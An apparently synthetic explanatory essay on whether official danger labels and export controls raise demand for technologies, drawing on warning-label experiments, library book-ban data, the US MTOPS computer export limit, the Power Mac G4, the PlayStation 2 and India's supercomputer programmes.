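# Does naming a technology dangerous make it more desirable? Export limits, dual-use labels and frontier AI models

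## How an official danger label could raise demand, investment and rivalry

Governments restrict some technologies because people could use them to do serious harm, and they often use performance measures to decide which ones. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers and of encryption with long keys. Since 2022 it has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several jurisdictions now attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Governments make these rules to slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but in doing so they also tell the public that the capability exists and that they take it seriously. That message might make the technology more desirable, which could raise sales, attract investors or push rival firms and states to catch up. It might equally have very little effect, because people who want a powerful product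 usually want it for its power, and export rules drive some customers away.

### Thresholds, designations and licences

Most of the technologies at issue are dual-use, with both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. A fast computer can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that such technologies now come more often from commercial companies than from government programmes. Their makers therefore have customers and shareholders to impress.

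The main instrument is the export control, a rule that requires permission (a licence) or notice before a product or technical knowledge goes to certain countries or people. To get a licence, a company tells the government what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and officials agree, attach conditions or refuse. An export control amounts to a ban only when the policy is to refuse every application for a destination. Buyers in the exporting country usually need no licence.

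Officials can decide what a rule covers by setting a capability threshold, a measured level of performance above which the rule applies, or by naming a particular product, model or organisation. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, names organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. A designation is any official act that places something in a controlled or high-risk category.

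A numerical threshold covers every product that passes it, including products designed after officials wrote the rule. A maker can work out for itself that its product has passed the threshold, and can advertise the fact, without any official having examined the product. If products get faster every year and the threshold stays the same, ordinary products eventually pass it. When officials name a particular company or product, they have made a judgement about that case, but outsiders have to guess what they were judging. An organisation may be blacklisted because its technology is formidable or because it sold unremarkable goods to an army the government opposes.

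### Why a label might attract

An official danger label can work as a prestige signal, a mark that leads others to think more highly of a product or its maker. Buyers discount a seller's claim that its product is the most powerful on the market, because the seller would say so whether or not it were true. A regulator has no sales to gain, so when it rules that a computer is too fast to ship to certain countries without a licence, it incidentally vouches for the machine's speed. Apple exploited this effect in 1999, when its Power Mac G4 desktop computer crossed the American export limit.

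Restricting something may itself make it more appealing. Psychologists usually explain this by reactance theory. *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) describes how people whose freedom to do something is threatened feel an unpleasant pressure to restore that freedom, which they can do by doing the thing. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) pairs reactance theory with commodity theory, which predicts that people value a good more when they cannot get it, or can get it only with much effort.

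A label can also point people towards a use that few of them had considered. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this an attention hazard and defines it as the risk that comes from merely drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even when these are already public. He argues that somebody who wants to do harm has to search through an enormous number of possible methods, most of them poor, and that a government's list of its worst fears shortens the search. The argument extends to people with no wish to harm anyone, such as an investor who had never thought about a field until officials began to worry about it. Bostrom adds that an adversary who discovers that an idea is being concealed may infer that it is valuable and put more money into exploring it. As an example of suppression backfiring, he cites *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book,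 which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Rivals may treat the label as a target. Bostrom uses the related term "idea hazard" for cases in which merely showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try to build it. A numerical threshold also reveals the level of performance that a leading government considers strategically important, and a ministry can cite that figure in a budget request. If it does, the label has become a race accelerant, meaning anything that makes rivals develop a technology sooner or spend more on it than they otherwise would. But most of the effect Bostrom describes comes from the capability rather than the label, because rivals could have learned from the product itself that it was possible.

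Buyers who cannot get a product may also build their own, whether or not they think it prestigious. A weather service that cannot import a computer still needs one to make forecasts. Fear of refusal can be enough to change behaviour. CNAS reports that American officials keep planned controls quiet partly because adversaries who heard of them might stockpile. Whether refusal leads to a domestic industry depends heavily on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers outside the control. In the 1970s, according to CNAS, the United States dominated commercial nuclear energy enough to keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear facilities. Few technologies now have a single dominant supplier country.

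The label effect is the change in behaviour caused by an official statement that something is dangerous. It includes certification, attention and target-setting. The denial effect, which includes domestic production and stockpiling, is the change caused by being unable to get the product, or fearing this will happen. Reactance can belong to either. If a warning makes someone want to see a film more but stops nobody from watching it, that is a label effect. Wanting a detergent more because shops may stop selling it is a denial effect.

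### How much a buyer should learn from a label

The certification mechanism is the easiest to make precise, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a rational buyer should change its mind. Suppose a buyer gives a product a 20% chance of being top class. Suppose also that regulators label 90% of top-class products and, by mistake or excess of caution, 10% of the others. Then

P(top | label) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

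In a hypothetical market of 100 products, 20 are top class and 80 are ordinary. Regulators label 18 of the top-class products and 8 of the ordinary ones, so 18 of the 26 labelled products are top class.

If the threshold falls out of date and catches half of the ordinary products, the label covers eighteen top-class products and forty ordinary ones. The probability that a labelled product is top-class is then 18/58, or about 31%, up from 20%, which gives the buyer little reason to pay more. If the threshold eventually catches everything, the buyer learns nothing from the label and the probability stays at 20%.

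The result depends on the ratio between the two labelling rates, which is 9 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. An agency that fears blame for missing a threat will label too many products, which lowers the ratio. The absence of a label is also informative, because under the accurate rule the chance that an unlabelled product is top class falls to 2 in 74, or less than 3%. A maker whose product is just below the labelling threshold may therefore lose standing, which gives it a reason to cross the threshold even if the extra performance is of little use to anyone.

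The buyer's existing opinion of the product matters as much. A buyer who already gives it a 90% chance of being top class moves only to about 99% after seeing the label. If buyers can see the performance figure and the threshold is a cut-off on that figure, the label adds no evidence about performance. At most, buyers learn that a government cares. So the label should help obscure products most and products with well-known test results least.

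### Stigma, compliance costs and lost markets

A danger label can also reduce demand, through mechanisms that are easy to underrate because they are less paradoxical. In the simplest, which psychologists call tainted fruit, a warning makes a product less attractive because the product might do harm. For a company that buys the product, the harm may be to its reputation. Bostrom describes a signalling hazard in academia, where able researchers avoid a topic because working on it would make them look unserious. A bank or a university might avoid a "dangerous" supplier for much the same reason, even if it has no view on whether the danger is real.

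A danger label also brings expense and delay. Licence applications take staff and time, and a customer with a deadline may prefer a slightly worse product that can ship sooner. Laboratories that work with officially listed pathogens take on security and registration duties that other laboratories don't have. Export controls also shrink the market directly, which reduces the revenue a maker can spend on its next product. Investors can see these effects, so a label may lower their estimate of a company's sales even as it raises their opinion of its engineers.

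Esteem, demand and investment should therefore be measured separately. A danger label could win a product admirers at home, drive away its customers abroad, and prompt a foreign rival to start its own programme. Whether the label worked as advertising would depend on which of these effects is counted.

### Experiments on warning labels

In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels attract viewers, as "forbidden fruit", or deter them, as "tainted fruit". Gosselt and colleagues report that 360 American college students, half of them men, read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films, with the warnings printed in capitals between asterisks. In *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, Wren summarises the results of the three experiments. Warnings raised interest in violent programmes, especially when they came from the Surgeon General, the US government's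 leading spokesperson on public health. People who scored high on a questionnaire about resisting instructions were especially interested in the programmes with warnings. A label that added "viewer discretion is advised" drew more interest than one that only stated that the film contained some violence.

An authoritative official source, then, made the forbidden thing more attractive, as the label effect requires. In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) had earlier reported a similar result for speeches. They varied how likeable and how expert the censor was, and censorship increased people's desire to hear the speech in every case but one.

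Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the film results were largely due to brief descriptions and prominent labels. They showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the covers of real but little-known DVDs and games, with age and content symbols at their normal size. On a ten-point scale, the covers scored an average of 6.00 with no age symbol, 6.02 when the child was old enough for the product and 6.01 when the child was too young. Content warnings made the products less appealing to the 9- to 11-year-olds, whose average rating fell from 6.45 to 6.12. The forbidden fruit effect disappeared once the children had something besides the label and a brief description to judge by. A company choosing a computer or an AI model has far more information to judge by than a DVD cover provides.

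A second weakness is that people may want something without buying it. Bushman gave another 360 students a choice of cream cheeses. One group saw only the percentage of calories from fat, another saw that figure with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and the rest saw no label. Students who saw the warning wanted to taste the full-fat cheese somewhat more than those who saw only the percentage, but the difference was not statistically significant. They wanted it no more than students who saw no label. Both labelled groups then chose lower-fat cheese than the unlabelled group did. In *Forbidden Fruit*, Mann and Ward (2001) likewise found that people who had to avoid a food desired it more but did not end up overeating it.

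Bushman explained the cheese result by arguing that people readily believe violent television harms only other viewers, but can't believe that fat clogs only other people's arteries. The danger of a fast computer or a strong cipher falls mostly on third parties, so buyers have less reason to be put off by it. The deterrent effect in the cheese experiment may therefore not carry over to dual-use technology.

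*Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011) tried to determine whether labels attract young players because they forbid a game or because they show that it contains the violence those players want. In the study, 41 people chose repeatedly between pairs of invented game covers. Labels attracted players under 18 but made no difference to adults, whom the age limit did not bind. That supports the restriction explanation, though the study was tiny, and the violence label also had no effect on adults even though it forbids nothing. The study's method of comparing people bound by a rule with people who see the same label but remain free to buy is more useful than its result.

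Actual product bans are harder to study, but Mazis (1975) examined an ordinance that took phosphate detergents off the market. Shoppers who lost the detergents rated them more highly than a control group did, though their main reaction was to think less of the replacement.

### Library circulation after book bans

The best large-scale evidence comes from books. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, obtained circulation records from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022, a period in which school districts and public libraries withdrew hundreds of titles. They compared the 25 most frequently banned titles with 349 books on unrelated subjects that had circulated about as much beforehand. Their method, difference-in-differences, asks whether the gap between the two groups widened after a title's first ban:

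log(circulation) = title effect + state effect + month effect + β × (banned title, after its first ban) + error.

The title, state and month effects control for fixed differences between books and between places, and for changes that affected all books at once. The estimate of β was 0.113, which means that circulation of the banned titles rose by about 12% relative to the others over the following six months (exp(0.113) − 1 ≈ 0.12). The two groups had moved in parallel before the bans, so an earlier surge of interest is unlikely to explain the rise.

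In states with no bans at all, the rise was still about 11%. Readers there had lost access to nothing, so the denial effect cannot account for it. The remaining explanations are the label and the publicity around it, and the evidence favours publicity. For the other 443 banned titles, the estimated effect was about 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although their bans were just as official as those of the famous 25. Among the 25, the gains went to books that were highly visible on Twitter after the ban and to less experienced authors, while well-established authors gained nothing. Both patterns fit the Bayes example, in which news changes opinion of an obscure product much more than opinion of a familiar one.

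School libraries, which had to answer for their purchases, avoided books similar to the controversial titles that attracted individual readers. Education Week (2023) reported that schools in districts that had faced a book challenge in 2021–22 were 55% less likely to have acquired one of 65 new books with LGBTQ characters.

Firms and government agencies are institutions of that second kind. They buy through committees, with lawyers present, and they can run tests. Psychological reactance probably carries over to them only weakly, except perhaps when a head of government takes a refusal as a national insult. The informational effect carries over better, especially for an unknown company or an unfamiliar technology. Unlike library patrons, states can also build the restricted technology themselves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues warn that their results come from local bans and do not extend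 to a federal ban, which would leave readers with no other source. An export control is closer to a local ban for domestic buyers and to a federal ban for foreign buyers who have no other supplier.

### What would count as evidence

In real cases, the danger label, the refusal, the news coverage and the capability tend to arrive together. We would expect different people to respond, and at different times, depending on which of these is the cause.

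| Cause | Who should respond | When | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label effect | Anyone who learns of the designation, including buyers with free access | From the announcement | Near-identical products just above and just below the threshold |
| Denial effect | Buyers whom the rule shuts out, or who fear that it will | Before the rule starts (stockpiling) and after refusals | Buyers at home or in exempt countries |
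| Ordinary publicity | People who saw the coverage | During the coverage, then fading | Products with as much coverage and no official warning |
| Capability itself | Anyone with a use for the performance | From release or the first test results | Demand before the designation, and equally capable products without one |

The strongest single piece of evidence that the label itself raises demand would be a jump in orders immediately after a designation, from unrestricted buyers who already knew how well the product performed. A foreign programme that begins after an export refusal is evidence for the effect of denial instead, even if its founders often say the refusal insulted them. If the programme had funding before the designation, neither the label nor the denial can have started it, though either may have enlarged it.

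Product design also shows whether companies expect a label to help them. If they did, they would design products to land just above the threshold. Companies that trim performance to stay just below it evidently expect the paperwork and lost sales to outweigh the prestige. An advertisement that boasts of a restriction shows only that the seller expected it to impress buyers, and sales figures are needed to show whether it did. Officials and executives may slant their later explanations, since a minister seeking funds has reason to stress foreign hostility and a company fighting a rule has reason to stress the rivals it creates. Budgets, order books and internal documents from before the dispute deserve more weight.

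## The MTOPS limit on computer exports and the machines that crossed it

Apple's advertising for the Power Mac G4 is probably the best-known example of a company trying to profit from a danger label. In the autumn of 1999, Apple boasted that the American government restricted exports of its new desktop computer. The restriction was real but much milder than most retellings suggest, and Apple itself wanted the government to relax it.

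### How officials rated a computer

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began rating computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating is theoretical because an engineer can calculate it from the machine's design without running a program. A technical note in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export control list, divides the calculation into three steps.

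The engineer first calculates the speed of each arithmetic unit. If a unit takes t microseconds to add or multiply two floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part, which most scientific programs use), its rate is R = 1/t million operations per second. If addition and multiplication take different times, t is the shorter one. For whole-number arithmetic, the rate is divided by three, so R = 1/(3t).

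Next comes an adjustment for word length, WL, which is the number of bits in each number:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96.

At 64 bits L is 1, and at 32 bits it is 2/3. The result, TP, is the rating of a single unit. If several units share memory and work at the same time, the engineer combines them:

CTP = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + TP₃ + … + TPₙ),

where TP₁ belongs to the fastest unit.

Under the note, a unit that performs an addition and a multiplication in the same clock cycle counts as two units. Suppose a chip with such a unit runs at 100 megahertz and handles 64-bit numbers. A cycle lasts 0.01 microseconds, so R is 100 for each operation. L is 1, and the chip's rating is 100 + 0.75 × 100 = 175 MTOPS. If the chip handled only 32-bit numbers, the rating would be 66.7 + 50, or about 117 MTOPS.

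The same calculation applied to whole computers. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists manufacturers' estimates for the processors of the day. One 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon rated 1,283 MTOPS and each additional processor added about 1,100, so a machine with eight reached 8,983.

Processors without shared memory added less to a computer's rating. Their coefficient fell in stages from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number rose past 256, and slow connections reduced it further. The ratings of computers joined only by a local area network were not added together, so a room full of networked PCs legally had the rating of one PC.

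### Four tiers, licences and notices

The effect of a computer's rating depended on where the computer was going. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) placed every country in one of four tiers, according to how worried American officials were about computer sales there. By August 1999, when the Power Mac G4 appeared, the President had raised some of the original limits, and the rules were as follows.

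| Tier | Examples | Rule in August 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | South Korea, South Africa, most of Latin America | Licence above 20,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Civilian buyers: notice above 2,000 MTOPS, licence above 12,300. Military buyers: licence from 2,000 |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Exports essentially prohibited |

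Congress added the notice, a lighter procedure than the licence, for tier 3 in the defence authorisation act for 1998. An exporter who wanted to send a civilian buyer a computer above the notice level had to tell the Commerce Department, which consulted the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If none of them objected within ten days, the exporter could ship. If any did, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

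The government rarely objected to these exports. GAO found that between November 1997 and August 1999 it approved the export of 4,092 computers and processor upgrades above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 appeared to have needed a licence because of a sensitive buyer or use. India was the exception, with 79 of its 113 approved computers needing such a licence. Most civilian buyers outside India faced some paperwork and a ten-day wait for a machine above 2,000 MTOPS.

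### How the limit rose almost a thousandfold

At the start of the 1990s, the government called any machine of 195 MTOPS or more a supercomputer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions of the limit between 1993 and January 2002.

| Announced | Level (MTOPS) | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| September 1993, in force 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
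| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | Licences for civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Licences for civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Licences for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for all buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for all buyers in tier 3 |
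| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for all buyers in tier 3 |

On average the limit doubled about every ten months. Faster chips explain only part of this, because officials also began basing the limit on machines with more processors. They based the 12,300 MTOPS limit on a computer with eight Intel processors and the 190,000 MTOPS limit on one with 32. Faster processors and the larger number of them each contributed a factor of about four to the roughly fifteenfold rise between those two limits.

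The reasoning behind the increases came largely from two studies, published in 1995 and 1998, that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University. The studies argued that computers below a certain level of performance, the "lowest controllable level", are too small, cheap and numerous for any government to track, so a limit set below that level burdens exporters without stopping anyone. The 1998 study listed the factors that push this level up: the size and price of the machines, how many are installed, how far they depend on the vendor's support, whether a buyer can add processors later, and what suppliers outside the control will sell. A limit makes sense only if it is above the lowest controllable level and some important military work needs more performance than the limit allows.

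In its 1999 report to Congress, the White House concluded that military users ran significant work on computers of every speed, so no speed was harmless. It raised the limit anyway because it considered machines in that range too widely available to control. This weakens the limit as a danger label, since officials drew the line where they thought they could still keep track of faster computers, not where they judged computers to become more dangerous.

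GAO did not accept the justification, pointing out in 1999 that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". It also noted that American firms and their partners dominated the world market for fast computers, so foreign availability was lower than the White House implied. The Defense Department replied that manufacturers would produce millions of machines with four and eight processors. But an industry forecast the department had used put sales for 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 with eight.

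The evidence for the last increase was even weaker. The White House had predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making such a machine. The market that the industry feared losing was also small. In 2001, Commerce received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS. It approved 15, six of them for China. The change raised the American limit to 190,000 MTOPS, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum of 33 countries that coordinates dual-use controls, kept theirs at 28,000.

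Computer makers had asked for that increase through an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, whose letter started the review in August 2001. Industry leaders had also praised the first relaxation eight years earlier, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). Companies had no reason to lobby for the label's removal if they thought it would sell computers. Some may have enjoyed the prestige, but as a group they evidently expected to gain more from easier exports.

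### Ways round the limit

Some refused buyers got the machines anyway. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, write that the United States turned down several Russian requests for computers for nuclear work. Russia then reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. The laboratory had work for the machines and had asked for them before anyone refused, so prestige isn't needed to explain its demand.

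A legal alternative was to join ordinary computers into a cluster, with each machine working on part of a problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit was 28,000. One cluster it pictured was in a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers. GAO concluded that a system for controlling individual machines could not keep high-performance computing from the countries that worried the US government.

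The 70,000 figure should be treated with caution because it adds up the ratings of clustered computers and ignores the time they spend exchanging results. Livermore's analysts thought clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some problems cannot be split into parts. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory also said that running a cluster was harder than building one.

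In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because of clusters, and in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would give countries computers they had struggled to build. These positions are consistent if clusters can replace a large computer for some tasks but not others. The State Department argued that clusters had made control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine.

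By then government experts and the industry agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure. It ignored how fast a computer could fetch data from memory, and it gave credit for short arithmetic operations that were of little use in weapons research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop here is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The new measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies each processor's peak rate by a weight:

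APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and officials considered them the most valuable for military work. With the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), a vector machine reached it at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary cluster-like machine at 2.5. The bureau chose this level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. It also expected fewer questions from people with personal computers, who had had to deal with rules for supercomputers.

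Replacing MTOPS did not settle how to measure computing power. *Back to Bits* (2025), a paper on how to compare computing systems, cites the changing correction factors in these export rules as evidence that counting floating-point operations is an inadequate measure of performance. A limit on computing power depends on what regulators choose to count, and that choice determines which products companies can claim have crossed it.

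### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. Accounts usually give its rating as 2,775 MTOPS, which TechJunkie, a technology website, assigns to the 450-megahertz model. That figure is right, since GAO's table of manufacturers' estimates lists 2,469 MTOPS for the 400-megahertz chip, which scales to about 2,778 at 450 megahertz.

The formula gives the exact number. In each cycle the G4's vector unit can perform four 32-bit multiplications and four 32-bit additions, while its ordinary floating-point unit performs one 64-bit multiplication and one 64-bit addition. At 450 megahertz:

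- vector multiplications: 4 × 450 × 2/3 = 1,200
- vector additions: 0.75 × 1,200 = 900
- 64-bit multiplication and addition: 0.75 × (450 + 450) = 675
- total: 2,775 MTOPS.

About three-quarters of the rating therefore came from the vector unit, which Apple sold as the Velocity Engine. Without it, the chip would have rated roughly 790 MTOPS, far below every limit. The G4 exceeded the limit because the formula counted short operations, which the government dropped in 2006 because they made cheap chips look better at scientific work than they were. Apple's customers may have valued those operations more than a weapons designer would. Apple (2000) advertised the machine to creative professionals and said it ran programs such as Adobe Photoshop over 50% faster than PCs with an 800-megahertz Pentium III.

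The rating had only a modest legal effect. Americans and customers in tier 1 and tier 2 countries could buy the computer without a licence. Civilians in China or Russia could buy it after the ten-day notice, unless an agency objected. Military buyers in tier 3 countries needed a licence. Tier 4 countries normally could not buy it, but they could not buy most slower computers either, because anti-terrorism controls there began at 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s.

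The 50 tier 3 countries were not under a ban. In the preceding 21 months, the government had approved computers for them with an average rating of 3,568 MTOPS, higher than even a 500-megahertz G4 would have earned. The Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods, administered the rule, and as TechJunkie notes, no agency ever classed the G4 as a weapon. Later accounts overstate the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* says that the Pentagon banned sales in 50 countries and that the G4 became the first PC to be classed as a weapon.

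It was also not a "supercomputer" by government definition in 1999, although Tom's Hardware quotes another website as saying it was. The Bureau of Export Administration had deleted that word from its regulations in January 1996. The official term for a machine above the limit was "high performance computer".

Apple used the weapon story in its own advertising. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer while a narrator explained how the government had classified it. The advertisement ended with the line "As for Pentium PCs, well, they're harmless."

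By the time the advertisement ran, the government had already announced that the restriction would end. According to a Bureau of Export Administration transcript, the White House chief of staff, John Podesta, said at a briefing on 1 July 1999, two months before the launch, that a laptop above 2,000 MTOPS would be available by the autumn for a few thousand dollars. He gave this as a reason for relaxing the controls. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House said it expected companies to sell single chips above that level from late 1999. Officials had foreseen ordinary computers like the G4 and decided they did not need controlling.

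The notice level and the military licence level were due to rise to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, well above any G4 that Apple sold, so Apple's machine had its special status for less than five months. TechJunkie gives the new level as 28,000, which in fact came with the August 2000 revision, and Tom's Hardware gives it as 6.5 gigaflops, which confuses MTOPS with gigaflops. During those months, according to TechJunkie, Apple also fought the rule it was using in its advertising. The two efforts were consistent because the advertisement was aimed at buyers the rule did not affect, while the lobbying concerned those it did. The affected market was also small. GAO found that only about 6% of American exports of high performance computers in 1996 and most of 1997 had gone to tier 3.

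### Did the restriction sell any Macs?

Buyers in the United States could freely buy the computer, so any extra demand there would have come from the label, not from being denied the product. Such an effect is plausible because shoppers at the time often compared computers by clock speed, which made a 400-megahertz G4 look much slower than a 733-megahertz Pentium III. The government's formula rated the G4 at 2,469 MTOPS and the Pentium at 1,710, and the export limit applied only to the G4. This gave customers who distrusted Apple's speed claims some outside support for them, though customers who read the magazines' speed tests needed it less.

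Sales figures cannot show whether this happened, because Apple could not get enough chips. On 13 October 1999, six weeks after the launch, Apple responded to a shortage of 450-megahertz processors by putting a 400-megahertz chip in its $2,499 model without lowering the price. It restored the line to 400, 450 and 500 megahertz on 16 February 2000, again without changing prices. The shortage began while the restriction was in force and outlasted it. A company that sells every computer it can build will report the same sales whether or not its advertising works, and some customers probably waited for the faster chips to return. Weekly orders and cancellations would be more useful than shipments.

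Comparing sales of Apple's G4 with sales of PCs using AMD's Athlon chip could separate the effect of the export rule from that of the advertising. The 700-megahertz Athlon, on sale by October 1999, rated 2,130 MTOPS and so fell under the same notice requirement as the G4. If crossing the limit attracted buyers by itself, it should have helped PCs with that chip too. If only Apple gained, the cause was the advertisement with the tanks or something else about the Mac. For now, the episode is evidence only of what Apple's marketers expected, not of higher sales.

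### The PlayStation 2

A few months later, Japan applied its own export controls to a games console, the PlayStation 2, which Sony had put on sale there on 4 March 2000. In April the trade ministry designated it a general-purpose product with possible military uses, so exporters might need permission to ship it. The concern was that its graphics hardware could process images quickly enough to help guide a missile. The ministry soon eased the restriction.

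Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles, more than 30,000 a day, by the time of the designation. Those buyers wanted a new games machine, and the label cannot have influenced them. It also did not stop anyone in Japan from buying a console afterwards.

The label could still have increased demand from April onwards, but the Japanese sales figures would be a poor test. Consoles usually sell fastest in their first weeks, so a label effect might show up only as a slower decline, and nobody knows how steep the decline would otherwise have been. Abroad, the news reached people who could not yet buy the console, because Sony did not release it in North America and Europe until the autumn. By then, buyers had seen months of other coverage. Advance orders from American shops just before and just after the April reports would be the best place to look for an effect.

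## India and China after being refused supercomputers

The US government withheld export licences for the machines that India's weather forecasters and China's supercomputing centres wanted to buy, and both countries went on to build their own supercomputers. The dates only partly support popular accounts of these computers as a proud answer to an American refusal. India decided to build its own after long delays over one American computer, but years before the deal for another collapsed. The Chinese computer that became the world's fastest in 2016 came from a group that had used Chinese processors for years.

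### The smaller Cray

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an X-MP/24 supercomputer for weather forecasting from Cray Research, the leading American maker. The US government wanted Americans to operate the machine or inspect it without warning, and India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. The Christian Science Monitor reported in December 1986 that the United States had apparently dropped these demands, and that the impasse had led India to consider a Japanese model.

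India settled for a smaller machine, the X-MP/14, in October 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the agreement ended an embarrassing stalemate days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. K. Natwar Singh, a junior foreign minister, defended the compromise in parliament the next month. The X-MP/14 "meets India's needs", Singh said in the answer printed in Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), and it used the same type of processor as the larger model, but had one instead of two. The United States had therefore allowed India the same technology with less capacity.

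The computer went into service in March 1989 at the national forecasting centre, NCMRWF. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct American guard until 1994.

Prestige did play a part in these negotiations. In an October 1987 letter to President Reagan (National Security Archive, 1987), Gandhi wrote that the supercomputer and a fighter aircraft project "appear to have acquired a special symbolic status". The symbolism in that passage concerns relations between the two governments. American permission would show that the United States trusted India, which is a different appeal from that of owning a technology officially labelled dangerous.

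### PARAM and the other Indian machines

L. M. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, says India decided in 1987 to build a supercomputer because of the delay in getting the Cray and a belief that Indian engineers were good enough to do it. In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, Patnaik writes that the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 and gave it 375 million rupees for three years. Patnaik converts this to about $12 million, which fits the exchange rate of the mid-1990s, but at the 1988 rate it was closer to $27 million.

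C-DAC was not the only Indian organisation building such machines.

| Machine | Builder | Start | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flosolver | National Aerospace Laboratories | 1986 | Airflow calculations |
| CHIPPS | C-DOT, a state telecommunications centre | February 1988 | Weather forecasting and radio astronomy |
| PARAM | C-DAC | August 1988 | General scientific work |
| PACE | ANURAG, a defence laboratory | August 1988 | Aircraft design |
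| ANUPAM | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre | 1991–92 | The nuclear centre's own calculations |

Flosolver was running in 1986, while the Cray talks were still going on. Its engineers wanted it because their old mainframe was too slow and because foreign laboratories were building similar machines. By the time C-DAC was funded, India knew that a Cray was coming for the weather forecasters, so PARAM was hardly a replacement for that one machine.

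The terms of the Cray sale shut out the people with the strongest practical need for a supercomputer. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the weather centre had turned away scientists who wanted to use the Cray for work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Bhabha's scientists estimated that they needed a sustained speed of 200 megaflops (million floating-point operations per second). Patnaik writes that they decided to build their own machine because of the "vulnerability" of their programme. This is a denial effect that can be explained without prestige.

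The best-known version of the story concerns a second Cray, which the Indian Institute of Science had ordered for $10 million. Outlook India's *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes* says Gandhi responded to the refusal of this machine by asking why India couldn't make one. But the sale did not collapse until December 1992, sixteen months after C-DAC finished its first full-size PARAM. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports that the United States wanted Cray staff at the institute to watch how the machine was used, and India would not accept them. A long dispute over the second Cray may have helped C-DAC keep its funding, but the sale collapsed too late to have prompted the programme.

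### How PARAM compared with a Cray

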